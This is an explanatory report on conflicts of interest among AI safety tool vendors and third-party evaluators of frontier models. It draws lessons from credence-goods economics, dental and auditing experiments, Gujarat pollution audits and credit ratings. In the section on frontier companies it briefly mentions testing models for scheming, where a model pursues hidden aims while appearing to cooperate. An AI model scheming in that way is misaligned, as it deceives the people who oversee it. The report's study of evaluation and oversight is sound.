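# Conflicts of interest in the market for AI safety tools and third-party evaluation

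## Who sells AI safety tools and evaluations, and who pays for them

AI safety tools protect AI systems against misuse and failure, and evaluations test how dangerous or dependable those systems are. Security companies, consultancies and standards bodies sell these tools and evaluations, mostly to businesses that have built somebody else's AI model into their own work. A smaller group of nonprofits, firms and government institutes examines the most capable general-purpose models at the frontier AI companies that develop them, such as Anthropic and OpenAI. Many public claims about the dangers of AI, and about how well a particular safeguard works, come from these sellers and examiners. They often know the subject better than anyone else, but many of them stand to gain from a particular conclusion.

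### What a conflict of interest is

Someone trusted to judge or report something has a conflict of interest if they stand to gain from one answer, whether or not the gain changes the answer. Under the OECD's *Guidelines for Managing Conflict of Interest in the Public Service*, a conflict exists where an official has private interests that "could improperly influence" official work. Once an interest has in fact compromised the work, the OECD prefers the terms misconduct, abuse of office or corruption. An evaluator with a conflict of interest may therefore have written an honest report, and pointing out the conflict neither accuses the evaluator of dishonesty nor refutes the report.

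The OECD's distinction between actual, potential and apparent conflicts of interest applies readily to AI. An evaluator has an actual conflict if she owns shares in a developer while testing its model. If she owns the shares but works only on a project that has no bearing on the developer or its competitors, the conflict is potential, and it becomes actual when her employer moves her to the developer's model. The conflict is merely apparent if colleagues believe she still owns shares that she sold long ago.

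Other bodies call this last kind a perceived conflict and define it more broadly. *Definition*, from the Victorian Public Sector Commission (VPSC) in Australia, requires only that people could reasonably believe that a private interest might influence the work. That test suits AI evaluation better, because readers of a safety report can rarely find out what its writers had in mind. The interest need not be financial. The OECD includes affiliations and family ties, and treats an official's negotiations over a future job as a widely recognised case.

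### Businesses that buy protection

*Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury et al., 2026) distinguishes frontier companies, which build general-purpose AI, from enterprises, which use it in their own sectors. Enterprises are the customers in the first market. A bank with a customer-service chatbot, for example, might buy any of four things from a vendor.

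A guardrail is software, usually a classifier, that screens an AI model's inputs and outputs and blocks those it flags as harmful. A bank might use one to stop its chatbot from revealing account details. Cisco sells guardrails as part of its AI Defense product.

Red teaming means testing a system by trying to make it fail or cause harm. The client receives a list of the attacks that worked, often with advice on fixes. HackerOne, a company that organises outside security researchers, sells red teaming for AI systems.

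Monitoring products record what a system does after launch and alert staff when something looks wrong. They have become more important as businesses deploy agents, AI systems that take actions such as changing files. Rubrik, a data security company, sells a product that can also reverse an agent's actions.

The international standards organisation ISO, which does not certify anything itself, defines certification in *Conformity assessment* as written assurance from an independent body that a product or process meets specific requirements. Certification of AI systems is new. The UK government's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025) describes a service similar to certification, in which the British Standards Institution (BSI) charges clients to check their algorithms, models and datasets, following technical standards.

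The client chooses the vendor and pays for the service. *Mapping of the AI and software security services market* (2026) surveyed 50 AI security providers for the UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. Annual subscription was the most common payment arrangement, covering about a third of the services the providers discussed. Clients paid £50,000 a year or more for 37% of services and nothing for 35%.

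Normally the client also sees the results first, and outsiders learn only what the client or the vendor decides to publish. If a guardrail misses an attack on the bank's chatbot, the vendor may lose a contract and the bank may face a regulator and angry customers, but the customers whose records leaked had no say in the purchase. The bank was also badly placed to judge what it bought. Kalkar and colleagues point out that enterprises rarely have the information from the developer that they would need to run tests in their own setting. Even a year without incidents is weak evidence that the guardrail works, because there may have been no attacks. Economists use the term "credence good" for a product whose quality the buyer cannot judge even after buying it.

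Certification fits this pattern less well. The business pays for a certificate mainly to show it to customers and business partners, who then rely on a judgement that the business bought. This makes certification similar to the second market.

The UK government's *Cyber security sectoral analysis 2026*, published in May 2026, has the latest official count of firms selling AI security. It identified 111 firms, active and registered in the UK, that explicitly offer cyber security for AI systems, up from 66 a year earlier. Forty per cent of the 111 have their headquarters in the United States. For 32 of them, AI security is the main or only business, and these specialists had an estimated £69.4 million in revenue and 417 full-time staff. The other 79 sell AI security alongside many other things, and the researchers could not isolate that income, so £69.4 million understates the total. The study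 classified firms by what they advertise online, and found that 57% offered security for AI models, 41% protection for running systems and infrastructure, and 21% red teaming or penetration testing (simulated break-ins).

DSIT's *Assuring a Responsible Future for AI* (November 2024) gives a broader and much larger estimate. It covers "AI assurance", which includes everything from advice and training to technical tools for assessing AI systems. It counted 524 firms in the UK, with about 12,600 employees and £1.01 billion in gross value added (the value of what firms produce minus the cost of what they buy in). Only 84 of these firms were specialists, and 225 were AI developers, so the count includes many companies whose systems an outsider might want to examine. It also leaves out many of the second market's examiners, because it excludes nonprofits and universities on the grounds that they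 do not provide commercial services.

Forecasts for this industry deserve less weight than the counts. In 2024 DSIT estimated that the market could pass £6.53 billion by 2035. Ten months later the UK government's roadmap put the figure at more than £18.8 billion, provided that barriers to the wide adoption of AI fall. Both documents set out to promote the industry. But the roadmap acknowledges that firms that assess other companies' AI make up a relatively small part of the market, and that the quality of what the market supplies is "currently unclear".

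### Frontier companies under examination

In the second market, evaluators examine frontier companies, which are often also their customers. They check, for example, whether a new model could help someone build a biological weapon or break into computer networks, and whether the developer's safeguards would hold. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) lists organisations that could do this work, including specialised nonprofits and companies, law and accounting firms, penetration testers and government bodies. Two that are often mentioned are METR, which tests how much a model can do on its own, including AI research, and Apollo Research, which looks for scheming, in which a model pursues hidden aims while appearing to cooperate. Larger commercial firms are also entering the market. In 2026, Anthropic joined with the consultancy Accenture to set up a full evaluation practice.

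According to Kalkar and colleagues, frontier AI companies largely decide what outsiders assess, who runs the tests, who pays, what the public gets to read and how to interpret the results. Companies commission and pay for some evaluations. In others, a company voluntarily lets an evaluator test its model without paying a fee, but still sets the terms. All four authors work for organisations in the evaluation field and would benefit from more demand for evaluations. Their description nonetheless matches one from the industry. The Frontier Model Forum, an association of frontier AI companies, writes in its report series *Implementing Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* that developers bring in outside assessors at the times and depths most likely to yield useful results, which leaves developers to choose those times and depths.

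The company whose model is evaluated usually sees the results first, and its agreement with the evaluator determines how much is published. Other readers depend on what is published. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (Dave, Truong and colleagues, 2026) describes regulators who cannot observe a model's capabilities directly and act on public scores, incident reports and news coverage. If the evaluator misses a dangerous capability, the people harmed may include some who never used the model and had no say in choosing the evaluator.

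Taxpayers fund government institutes, but the institutes still need access to models, computing power and testing tools. Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2026) argue in *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* that most of these resources are controlled by the evaluated companies or by institutions in a few wealthy countries. They call an evaluation independent when the evaluators can use their own judgement and communicate their findings without undue influence from the developer or the infrastructure supplier. Evaluators must also be able to repeat their tests and sustain the work over time. Taking part in an evaluation can fall far short of this standard. In a 2025 joint test of AI agents led by Singapore and the United Kingdom, Kenya's institute designed tasks on fraud and phishing and translated test data into Kiswahili, but no record shows it running the models.

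These arrangements are changing quickly. Illinois enacted a law in July 2026 that will require large frontier developers to undergo annual independent audits from 2028. In September 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI promised to host embedded evaluators, whose staff work inside the company with nearly the same access as employees. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) proposes that these evaluators keep full editorial control and accept no payment that depends on their findings.

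### First, second and third parties

Companies often describe an outside examination as "third-party", a phrase with several meanings. ISO/IEC's *Conformity assessment* (2020), a vocabulary standard for testing and inspection, defines three types of assessment. In a first-party assessment, the provider checks its own product, as when a developer tests its own model. A second-party assessment is done by someone with a user's interest in the product, such as a bank trying out a model before buying it, or a consumer group or regulator protecting the public. A third-party assessment is done by a body that is independent of the provider and has no user interest. If an outside consultant acts for the developer and under its control, the assessment is still first-party.

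The standard also distinguishes independence, which is freedom from another organisation's control, from impartiality, which is objectivity about the outcome. Discussions of AI evaluation often blur the two. A testing laboratory that takes no orders from the developer can still lack impartiality because it expects to lose its largest client if the model fails.

Researchers who study AI audits tend to classify auditors by whether they have a contract with the developer. If a developer pays an outside laboratory that chooses its own methods, the assessment could well be third-party under the ISO/IEC definitions. *Addressing the regulatory gap* (2024) classes it as second-party, because only an organisation with no contract with the developer counts as a third party. *AI auditing* (2024) goes further and classes the laboratory as an internal auditor, together with the "independent auditors"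 required under the European Union's Digital Services Act. *Outsider Oversight* (2022) notes that some people would call such a contractor a third party, but that its work may not count as external oversight because the developer pays for it.

The stricter usage is useful because it draws attention to payment. It also exposes a trade-off between independence and access to information. *AI auditing* explains that the audited company often selects and pays auditors who have a contract, while auditors without one struggle to get the information they need for a thorough investigation. In the broad sense, a third-party evaluator is any organisation, separate from the developer and its customers, that tests an AI system or reviews a developer's safety claims. This definition does not specify who chose the evaluator, who paid, or who could withhold the findings.

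The term "third-party" also doesn't specify the evaluator's task. The Frontier Model Forum, which uses the term for outside assessors in general, lists three uses for outside assessment. For confirmation, outsiders check the developer's completed work. They may rerun a test whose result fell just short of a danger threshold, or examine whether a biology test measures the ability to make a weapon or only general knowledge of microbes. They may also review the whole argument from test results to the conclusion that a model is safe. For robustness, outsiders apply their own methods, including attacks on the safeguards, to see whether the developer's conclusion holds. For supplementation, specialists contribute knowledge or labor to the developer's own work rather than checking it, for example by designing a biosecurity test for its internal team.

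Only confirmation and robustness involve checking the developer's claims. Supplementation can make the developer's own testing much better, but the outside experts are then helping to produce those claims. A statement that outside experts "took part in testing" could describe any of the three.

### Alarm and reassurance

A company that sells protection does better when its customers are worried. In DSIT's survey, AI security providers who saw little interest from clients most often said that the clients did not prioritise security, underestimated the likelihood or impact of a breach, or thought their existing measures were sufficient. About half chose legislation when asked what would encourage them to offer more services. In the UK government's sectoral analysis, many cyber security firms of all kinds named "do nothing" as their biggest competitor, and some wanted the government to make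 security measures compulsory. These firms may well be right about their clients, but they would also earn more if everyone agreed with them. A vendor also wants customers to have confidence in its product, so it has reason to exaggerate both the threat and how well the product protects against it.

An evaluator hired by the company whose model it evaluates has an incentive to report few problems. The company wants to release the model and would rather receive a report that raises no obstacles than one that causes a delay, and the evaluator wants to be hired again. Dave and colleagues count it as a possible conflict of interest when evaluators take money from the model providers they evaluate, or sell them other services.

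An organisation can have incentives both to exaggerate risk and to play it down. A nonprofit whose donors fear an AI catastrophe may gain from alarm while depending on a developer's goodwill for access. A security firm can sell a red-team test that finds a weakness, then a guardrail to fix it, then a second test showing that the guardrail works. The OECD gives an older example of such a double role, in which an accounting firm audits a client's books and also sells it consulting.

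## How a conflict of interest changes what gets found and reported

A security firm that tests a bank's chatbot and then sells the bank a guardrail is in much the same position as a car mechanic, who decides what is wrong with a car and earns money from repairing it. Few drivers can tell whether the repair was necessary. Economists have studied this problem since Darby and Karni's *Free Competition and the Optimal Amount of Fraud* (1973), which added credence goods, whose quality buyers may never be able to judge, to an older classification. That classification covered search goods, such as a coat, which buyers can judge before they pay, and experience goods, such as wine, which they can judge once they have tried them.

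### Experts who diagnose and treat

*On Doctors, Mechanics, and Computer Specialists* (Dulleck and Kerschbamer, 2006) models a customer who has either a minor or a major problem. A cheap treatment fixes only the minor problem, and an expensive treatment fixes both. The customer knows something is wrong but not how serious it is, and the expert diagnoses the problem. The expert can then provide the cheap treatment for a major problem (undertreatment), provide the expensive one for a minor problem (overtreatment), or provide the cheap one and bill for the expensive one (overcharging).

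Car repair customers notice undertreatment because the car still does not run. An overtreated customer gets a working car and has no sign that a cheaper repair would have been enough. In AI security, even undertreatment can go unnoticed as long as nobody attacks the chatbot.

The temptation comes from the difference in profit. Suppose, with invented figures, that a vendor can make the chatbot safe by changing its settings, which costs the vendor £5,000 in staff time and sells for £8,000, a profit of £3,000. Installing a guardrail costs the vendor £10,000 and sells for £40,000, a profit of £30,000. The vendor earns £27,000 more by recommending the guardrail, regardless of which one the bank needs.

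Liability and verifiability limit the abuse. Liability rules out undertreatment because the expert must answer for a treatment that fails to solve the problem. Verifiability rules out overcharging because the customer can check which treatment the expert provided. For example, a mechanic who hands over the replaced part makes the repair easier to verify.

Prices have to remove the remaining temptation. If the expert is liable but the customer cannot check the work, the expert will provide the cheap treatment and bill for the expensive one unless both have the same price. If the customer can check the work, the expert will still recommend the more profitable treatment unless the profit on both is equal. In the model, experts choose such prices voluntarily because customers can work out from a price list what the expert is tempted to do. This result assumes that customers are alike and stay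 with the expert who diagnosed them. With neither liability nor verifiability, the expert always provides the cheap treatment and charges for the expensive one, and customers who foresee this may stop buying.

AI security companies are unlikely to profit equally from guardrail subscriptions and advice on settings. Supplying existing software to one more client costs little, so most of the subscription price may be profit, while advice takes up staff time.

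A more practical remedy is to separate diagnosis from treatment. Dulleck and Kerschbamer give the example of separating doctors from pharmacies, since a doctor who earns nothing from a drug has no financial reason to over-prescribe it. Similarly, a bank could hire its red team from a firm that doesn't sell guardrails. But separation can make fixes more expensive, because the firm that found a weakness already knows the system and could often fix it for less than a newcomer.

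*The Economics of Credence Goods* (Dulleck, Kerschbamer and Sutter, 2009) tested the theory in a laboratory experiment with 936 participants. Liability was crucial to making the market efficient and verifiability had only a minor effect, although in theory either should be enough. Competition lowered prices but did not make the market more efficient when sellers were not liable. A bank might therefore gain more from a contract that makes the vendor pay for failures than from a right to inspect the vendor's work. Such a contract is hard to enforce because failures are not always the vendor's fault. A repaired car can break down months later for an unrelated reason, and a chatbot can leak because the bank changed its settings. Liability also does not stop a vendor from selling more protection than the bank needs.

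### A test patient at 180 dentists

Evidence of overtreatment is often ambiguous. Dulleck and Kerschbamer cite a Swiss study in which the average person was a third more likely to undergo one of seven major operations than a doctor or a member of a doctor's family, but this may be because doctors want fewer operations. Gottschalk, Mimra and Waibel avoided this ambiguity in *Health Services as Credence Goods* (2020) by sending dentists a patient whose correct treatment the researchers already knew.

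The patient, a man in his twenties, had slight decay between two teeth, but it had not gone through the enamel. Swiss guidelines advise against filling such a tooth, and four dentists who worked with the researchers each concluded independently that he needed no treatment. The researchers picked 180 dentists at random in the canton of Zurich. In 2016 the patient visited each one with the same X-ray and asked for a recommendation, and for a cost estimate if the dentist proposed treatment.

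Fifty of the 180 dentists (28%) recommended fillings. They proposed between one and six each, and together they named 13 different teeth. The average estimate was 535 Swiss francs.

Dentists with more free time were more likely to recommend unnecessary work. Gottschalk and colleagues measured free time by how soon a practice could offer an appointment. The average wait was 6.2 working days at practices that recommended a filling and 9.8 at the others. Dentists who owned their practice, and so kept the profit, were about 16 percentage points more likely to recommend a filling, though the statistical evidence was weak. The density of dentists in the area made no significant difference.

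Some of the 50 dentists may have made an honest mistake. But the advising dentists considered the case easy, and mistakes alone would not explain why the recommendations varied with the patient's clothes. When he mentioned no other source of advice, 38% of dentists recommended a filling if he wore cheap clothes and 20% if he wore a good suit. The link with waiting times is only a correlation, since less skilled dentists might have both fewer patients and worse judgement. Whatever the reason for the recommendation, the patient would have paid for a filling he didn't need, as a client does who buys an unnecessary guardrail.

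### The evaluator who wants to be hired again

An evaluator that sells no remedies may still want the next contract. If the company whose model it tests is also its client, it gains by softening a report when:

(rise in the chance of losing the client) × (value of future work) > (chance of being caught) × (cost to reputation)

The first term is how much candour changes the chance of losing the client. For an unpaid evaluator, the future work includes access to the company's next model. An evaluator can soften a report without saying anything false, by calling a finding "moderate" instead of "serious" or leaving it out of the summary.

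In a hypothetical example, an evaluator makes £500,000 a year from a client and expects the relationship to last two more years, so the future work is worth £1 million. A candid report would raise the chance of losing the client from 10% to 40%. If the evaluator softens the report, it has a 5% chance of being found out, which would cost it £4 million in other business. The table compares the evaluator's expected losses from the candid and softened reports, with one figure changed at a time.

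| Case | Expected loss from candour | Expected loss from softening | Does softening pay? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 30% × £1m = £300,000 | 5% × £4m = £200,000 | Yes, by £100,000 |
| Larger client (£1m a year) | 30% × £2m = £600,000 | £200,000 | Yes, by £400,000 |
| Longer relationship (five years) | 30% × £2.5m = £750,000 | £200,000 | Yes, by £550,000 |
| Random re-checks (15% chance of being caught) | £300,000 | 15% × £4m = £600,000 | No, it costs £300,000 |

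In the starting case, re-checks would remove the incentive to soften reports once they raised the chance of being caught above 7.5%. They need not catch most softened reports, provided the penalty is large. *Toward Explanatory Equilibrium* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion from a slightly different formula, in which someone caught misreporting also forfeits the gain, making misreporting a little less attractive.

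How much a damaged reputation hurts an evaluator depends on how much other business it has. If it earns nearly all its income from one developer, it has few other clients to lose, and a penalty that would deter a large firm may hardly matter to it. *Both eyes open* (2023) examines an additional penalty, in which a government pays private regulators of AI companies in advance and takes the money back if it later discovers wrongdoing at a company they oversaw. This works only if someone other than the regulators is also watching the companies.

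Evaluators have reason to worry about losing clients. In *How Do Consumers Motivate Experts?*, Hubbard (2001) found that California motorists were 30% more likely to return to a vehicle emission inspection firm that had passed their car than to one that had failed it. There is also evidence from company audits and credit ratings, where much more money is at stake.

### Bias without dishonesty

The formula describes an evaluator who knows that a report is too soft and weighs the consequences. Many people with a conflict of interest never make this calculation. *Conflicts of Interest and the Case of Auditor Independence* (Moore, Tetlock and colleagues, 2006) uses the term "moral seduction" for the way professionals become compromised, often without being aware of it.

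*Conflict of interest and the intrusion of bias* (Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman, 2010) reports three experiments that tested this idea. In the first, 139 auditors from a large accounting firm judged five hypothetical cases in which the accounting rules gave no clear answer. Half read that the company had hired them, and half that they were working for an outside investor. Those hired by the company accepted its accounts 29% of the time, compared with 21% for those working for the investor. The auditors also had to work out the correct figures themselves. The figures from those hired by the company again favored the company more, but this difference was not statistically significant.

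The gap of eight percentage points is modest, but the auditors had reasons to be careful. Their consent form was titled "Auditor independence and bias", and they had recently joined from Arthur Andersen, an accounting firm that shut down after being convicted of obstructing justice.

The second experiment examined what people privately believed. It involved 112 volunteers in groups of four, each with the buyer and the seller of a company and an adviser to each side. After advising their clients, the advisers gave the researchers a confidential estimate of the company's value. They earned a bonus if the estimate came within $3 million of an expert panel's figure, which was $14 million. The sellers' advisers put the value at $17.6 million on average, and the buyers' advisers at $9.8 million. These averages were $7.8 million apart, but the two groups' estimates of how much their roles had influenced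 them added up to only about $1 million.

Some advisers received a flat fee, while others earned more if their client did well. The two groups' private estimates did not differ significantly. In the third experiment every adviser received a flat fee, and the bias appeared again. When offered a bet, 57% of these advisers wagered that their estimate was within $1.5 million of the experts' figure, but only 25% of all estimates were that close.

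The volunteers were not professionals, and they risked no lawsuit. They may also have wanted to be consistent with what they had just told their clients. Even so, the results suggest that the ban on contingent payment that *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* proposes would solve only part of the problem, because an evaluator on a fixed fee still knows which answer the client hopes for.

Many judgments in AI evaluation are open to this kind of bias. If a model fails a hacking task after a software tool crashes, for example, the evaluator has to decide whether to treat the failure as reassuring or repeat the test. An evaluator working for the developer may accept the failure, while a vendor's researcher may try again until the attack succeeds, and both may be acting in good faith. Moore and colleagues argue that tougher penalties do little to reduce a bias that people do not notice in themselves.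 Random re-checks can still help, because a second evaluator can find honest errors as well as deliberate ones.

### What gets tested, what gets published and who is invited back

A report can mislead even if its writer is unbiased and every sentence is true, because it covers only the risks that someone chose to test. A company that expects an awkward result on biological weapons can commission a test of hacking instead. A vendor whose guardrail works well in English has little reason to test attacks in other languages. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a standard for reporting tests of chemical and biological risks, identifies selective testing and disclosure as a problem in AI reporting and warns that similar concerns could arise over safety.

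Vendors then choose which results to publish. Suppose a guardrail blocks 80% of attacks, and its vendor runs five honest tests with 50 new attacks in each. The results will differ by chance. If the vendor publishes only the best of the five, the published figure will be about 86% on average. A vendor that wants to show how dangerous unprotected models are can instead publish the test in which the most attacks succeeded.

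Developers have the same opportunity when they write a model card, the summary of features and test results that they publish with a model. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026) proposes better model cards but acknowledges that developers have an incentive to present their systems favourably and may disclose selectively. It suggests third-party audits as one remedy. *Evaluation Cards* (2026), a proposed reporting format, covers two things that a reader cannot learn from the published score alone: whether anyone tested earlier versions of the model without reporting the results, and whether the reported results come from a different version from the one released.

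Companies also choose their evaluators, and researchers who probe models risk losing access or receiving legal threats, according to Adan and colleagues. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) describes a March 2024 open letter in which more than 350 AI researchers and advocates asked for a safe harbour to protect independent evaluators from such consequences. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* warns that contracts could also discourage evaluators from raising concerns if the rules on notifying the developer and letting it review findings are too restrictive.

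When companies choose their own evaluators, reports can become more lenient even if no evaluator ever softens one. Imagine 50 strict evaluators, who report a serious problem in 40% of the models they test, and 50 lenient ones, who do so in 10%. Each evaluator tests one model per round, and companies stop hiring any that report a serious problem. After three rounds, about 11 of the strict evaluators and 36 of the lenient ones will still have work. A company may have good reason to drop an evaluator that raises false alarms, but this practice would also exclude evaluators that correctly reported problems.

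### When reputation keeps sellers honest

Vendors and evaluators depend on their credibility, so a firm known for bad judgement should lose business. This is the main argument for leaving the market to correct itself, and it has some support. Rasch and Waibel found that car repair garages with little concern for their reputation had a stronger incentive to overcharge. Deck and Tracy suggest in *Keeping a Clean Reputation* that competition for clients may make it unnecessary to require advisers to disclose their conflicts.

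Laboratory evidence is less encouraging. In the experiment by Dulleck and colleagues, letting sellers build a reputation had little influence. Mimra, Rasch and Waibel (2013), in *Price competition and reputation in credence goods markets*, also let sellers build reputations and found significantly more fraud when sellers competed on price than when prices were fixed. Low prices left less room for sellers to compete on quality.

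Reputation should work best when errors come to light and buyers can compare sellers. If several vendors' guardrails face the same new attacks and someone publishes all the results, a vendor that has exaggerated its performance will soon lose credibility. A penetration tester also has good reason to be thorough if real attackers regularly attack the systems it has approved. In the formula, the chance of being caught is high in both cases.

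Comparing opinions is harder when each one is expensive. The Zurich dentists charged an average of 93 francs for a diagnosis. Gottschalk and colleagues calculate that a second opinion was worth paying for if, before the first visit, the patient had put the chance of needing a filling below 47%. A second opinion on a frontier model could require months of work and the developer's permission. A second opinion may also do little to discipline the first expert. When the test patient mentioned that he had sent his X-ray to an online advice service, the rate of unnecessary recommendations did not fall significantly. In a field experiment on computer repairs, Bindra, Kerschbamer and colleagues found that showing the repairer another expert's opinion did not increase the rate of successful repairs or lower the average price.

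The kind of reputation that attracts business also depends on what the buyer wants. In Hubbard's study, firms' failure rates affected demand from motorists in general. This can protect motorists from firms that fail cars to sell repairs, but it also rewards firms that pass cars with dirty exhausts, which worsens the air for everyone. An evaluator known among developers for raising few objections may likewise gain clients, and the people who rely on its reports have no contract with it to cancel. If governments or insurers refused to accept reports from lenient evaluators, developers would have a reason to hire strict ones.

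Even a careful buyer will struggle to punish a vendor for exaggerated warnings. If the vendor predicts an attack and none comes, the buyer may conclude that the vendor's guardrail deterred it. An evaluator who wrongly calls a model safe is more likely to be exposed, but if the danger is a rare catastrophe, the evaluator may keep a good reputation for years before anyone discovers the mistake.

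## What happened in other industries when the inspected firm paid the inspector

In many industries the inspected party chooses and pays its inspector, an arrangement known as auditee-pays. Researchers have been able to check some of these inspectors' reports by repeating their measurements, such as those of smoke from a chimney. The best evidence comes from the Indian state of Gujarat, where researchers changed the arrangement for about half of a group of factories and kept it for the rest.

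### Pollution audits in Gujarat

Since 1996, factories in Gujarat with a high potential to pollute have had to submit a yearly environmental audit to the state regulator, the Gujarat Pollution Control Board. Originally, each factory hired and paid its own auditor. The auditor visited for about a day in each of three seasons, measured pollutants in the wastewater and chimney gases, and sent a report to the factory and the Board.

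The High Court of Gujarat, which created the system, had tried to limit the conflict of interest. Audit teams needed scientific qualifications and had to be recertified every two years. A team could audit at most 15 plants a year, and an audit firm could audit the same plant for at most three years in a row. The Board could strike off auditors who filed inaccurate reports.

These safeguards achieved little. Regulators, auditors and factories all told researchers that the audits were unreliable, and the Board gave the audits only a cursory review. Plants that reported paying for an audit paid about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) on average, but a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind in the area, cost about 40,000 rupees, so many auditors cannot have taken all the measurements they reported.

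In *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues worked with the Board to test an alternative. Their sample was the 473 plants around Ahmedabad and Surat that had to use private audit firms. They randomly assigned 233 of them to new rules for 2009 and 2010, while the other 240 carried on as before.

Under the new rules, the researchers assigned an auditor to each plant at random, so a plant could no longer choose a lenient one. They paid auditors a flat 45,000 rupees per plant from a central pool, which covered the cost of the measurements and left a modest profit. Staff from engineering colleges that did not compete for these audits repeated a random 20% of the readings, without warning and usually within a couple of weeks. In the second year, pay depended on accuracy. The half of the auditors whose readings best matched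 the re-checks earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

Near the end of the second year, the colleges also re-checked a sample of plants under the old rules, whose auditors had no warning that this might happen. Those auditors had reported 73% of plants at between 75% and 100% of the legal limit for particles in chimney gases, but the re-checks found only 19% in that range. The re-checks found 59% of plants above the limit, compared with 7% in the auditors' reports. They also found more very clean plants than the auditors had reported, perhaps because it was cheaper to write down a figure just below the limit than to measure a low one. Across all pollutants, the share of readings within the limits was 29 percentage points higher in the auditors' reports than in the re-checks.

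The new rules reduced this false compliance by 23 percentage points, or about 80%. Auditors under the new rules still reported 39% of plants as just under the particle limit, compared with 14% in the re-checks.

Several firms worked under both sets of rules at once, including 15 of the 34 active in 2010, so Duflo and colleagues could compare each of these firms with itself. A firm's readings were 18 percentage points less likely to show compliance at plants under the new rules, which changed who chose the auditor, who paid it and whether anyone might check its work. Because this difference appeared within the same firms, it doesn't seem to come only from the better terms attracting more honest auditors.

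Factories under the new rules also polluted less. About six months after the last audits, their pollution was 0.21 standard deviations (a measure of how widely readings vary) lower than that of the other plants. Most of the improvement was in water pollution, and the change in air pollution was not statistically significant. A few extremely dirty plants under the old rules account for part of the difference, which shrinks to between 0.11 and 0.14 when the researchers cap the most extreme readings.

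The share of readings within the legal limits hardly rose, because the plants that cleaned up were mostly the dirtiest ones, which faced the greatest risk of punishment if their pollution was reported accurately. The Board threatened closure or cut off utilities in under 10% of cases when a reading was less than one and a half times the limit, but in over 70% when it was more than ten times the limit.

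Duflo and colleagues cannot say how much each of the four changes contributed, because they introduced the first three together and the sample was too small to test each one separately. The changes also depend on one another. An auditor who receives more money but faces no re-checks can keep the money and still invent the readings. Re-checks are less effective if plants choose their auditors, because a reputation for leniency still brings in work. Random assignment helps little if the fee does not cover the cost of measuring.

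The accuracy bonus began a year after the rest of the package, so there is some evidence on its separate effect. Reported pollution at plants under the new rules fell during the first year, then jumped by 0.26 standard deviations just as the bonus started. This suggests that the bonus made reports more accurate, but the researchers did not randomise its timing, and something else may have changed that year. An AI company that paid evaluators through a neutral fund but still picked them would be copying one part of the package, and the trial provides no estimate of that part's effect on its own.

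The trial lasted only two years, and the re-checkers might have started colluding with auditors if it had run longer. Each year about 30% of plants submitted no audit, although adjusting for this changed the main results only slightly. Duflo and colleagues tentatively estimate that the reform cost $1,300 per plant and produced benefits worth $7,300, but these figures depend on strong assumptions about the harm pollution causes.

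### Who pays for a credit rating

A credit rating agency grades how likely a company is to repay its debts, from AAA at the top to D for default. Companies want high ratings because these let them borrow more cheaply. The agencies once charged the investors who used the ratings. In the early 1970s they began charging the companies they rated instead, at about the time cheap photocopying made it easy for investors to share ratings without paying. Published AI safety reports have the same problem, since few people will pay for a report they can read for free.

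Moody's switched to charging bond issuers for ratings in 1970, and its rival Standard & Poor's (S&P) did the same in July 1974. Jiang, Stanford and Xie (2011) compared the two agencies' ratings of the same corporate bonds, issued between 1971 and 1978, in *Does It Matter Who Pays for Bond Ratings?* While only Moody's charged issuers, its ratings were higher than S&P's. After S&P switched, its ratings rose until the difference disappeared. Because both agencies were rating the same bonds, a general improvement in companies' finances cannot explain the change.

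S&P's ratings rose by an average of about a fifth of a rating category, enough to save an issuer about $51,000 a year in interest at 1974 prices. They rose only for bonds whose issuers probably paid higher fees or had more to gain from a better rating, as one would expect if the agency were trying to please its most valuable clients.

Bonsall (2014), in *The impact of issuer-pay on corporate bond rating properties*, interprets the same change more favourably. He found that agencies paid by issuers became more accurate and timely at predicting default than agencies paid by investors. He attributes this to the better access to confidential information that an agency gets from a contract with the issuer. If so, the earlier ratings may have been too low because the agency knew too little.

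Both findings can be true, because an agency could have learned more about all its clients and still favoured the most profitable ones. The higher ratings alone therefore do not show that quality fell. Similarly, if an AI evaluator with a contract writes a more favourable report than one without, the contracted evaluator may be too lenient, or it may have seen safeguards that the other could not examine.

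Charging investors does not remove the conflict either. *Investor-Paid Credit Ratings and Conflicts of Interest* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2018) describes research in which participants' ratings were biased by the position of the investor they were working for. The bias was smaller when the rated company had more sophisticated investors, who could scrutinise the rating. An investor who owns a bond may not want it downgraded, just as a bank that has installed a chatbot may not want bad news about the model behind it.

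### More competition among raters

Regulators have often hoped that more competition would improve ratings. Becker and Milbourn (2011), in *How did increased competition affect credit ratings?*, tested this using the growth of Fitch, a third agency competing with S&P and Moody's. In the median industry, Fitch issued fewer than one in ten bond ratings in 1997 and about a third in 2007. Because Fitch grew faster in some industries than in others, they could examine whether S&P and Moody's behaved differently where Fitch gained more market share.

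The researchers found that S&P's and Moody's ratings rose as Fitch's market share grew. A typical increase in that share (one standard deviation, or 14 percentage points) went with a one-step upgrade, such as from A− to A, for about one company in five. When they controlled for each company's finances and other fixed characteristics, this fell to about one in nine, and the statistical evidence weakened.

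The ratings also became less informative. Agencies rate companies as either "investment grade" or the riskier "speculative grade". In one analysis, where Fitch had a small market share, speculative-grade companies were 7.7 times as likely as investment-grade ones to default within three years. Where Fitch had a large share, they were only 2.2 times as likely.

Becker and Milbourn's preferred explanation is that competition makes a good reputation less valuable. An agency that expects high profits for decades will not risk them to please one client, but it has less to lose if it is caught when rivals are going to take much of that future business anyway.

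In *Does Increased Competition Affect Credit Ratings?*, Bae, Kang and Wang (2015) dispute this finding. They also used Fitch's market share but controlled for unobserved differences between industries in another way, and found no relation between that share and the level of ratings. The original result could be misleading if Fitch happened to grow in industries whose ratings were rising for other reasons. Becker and Milbourn tried to rule this out, for example by predicting Fitch's later growth from its 1995 market share, but the disagreement remains.

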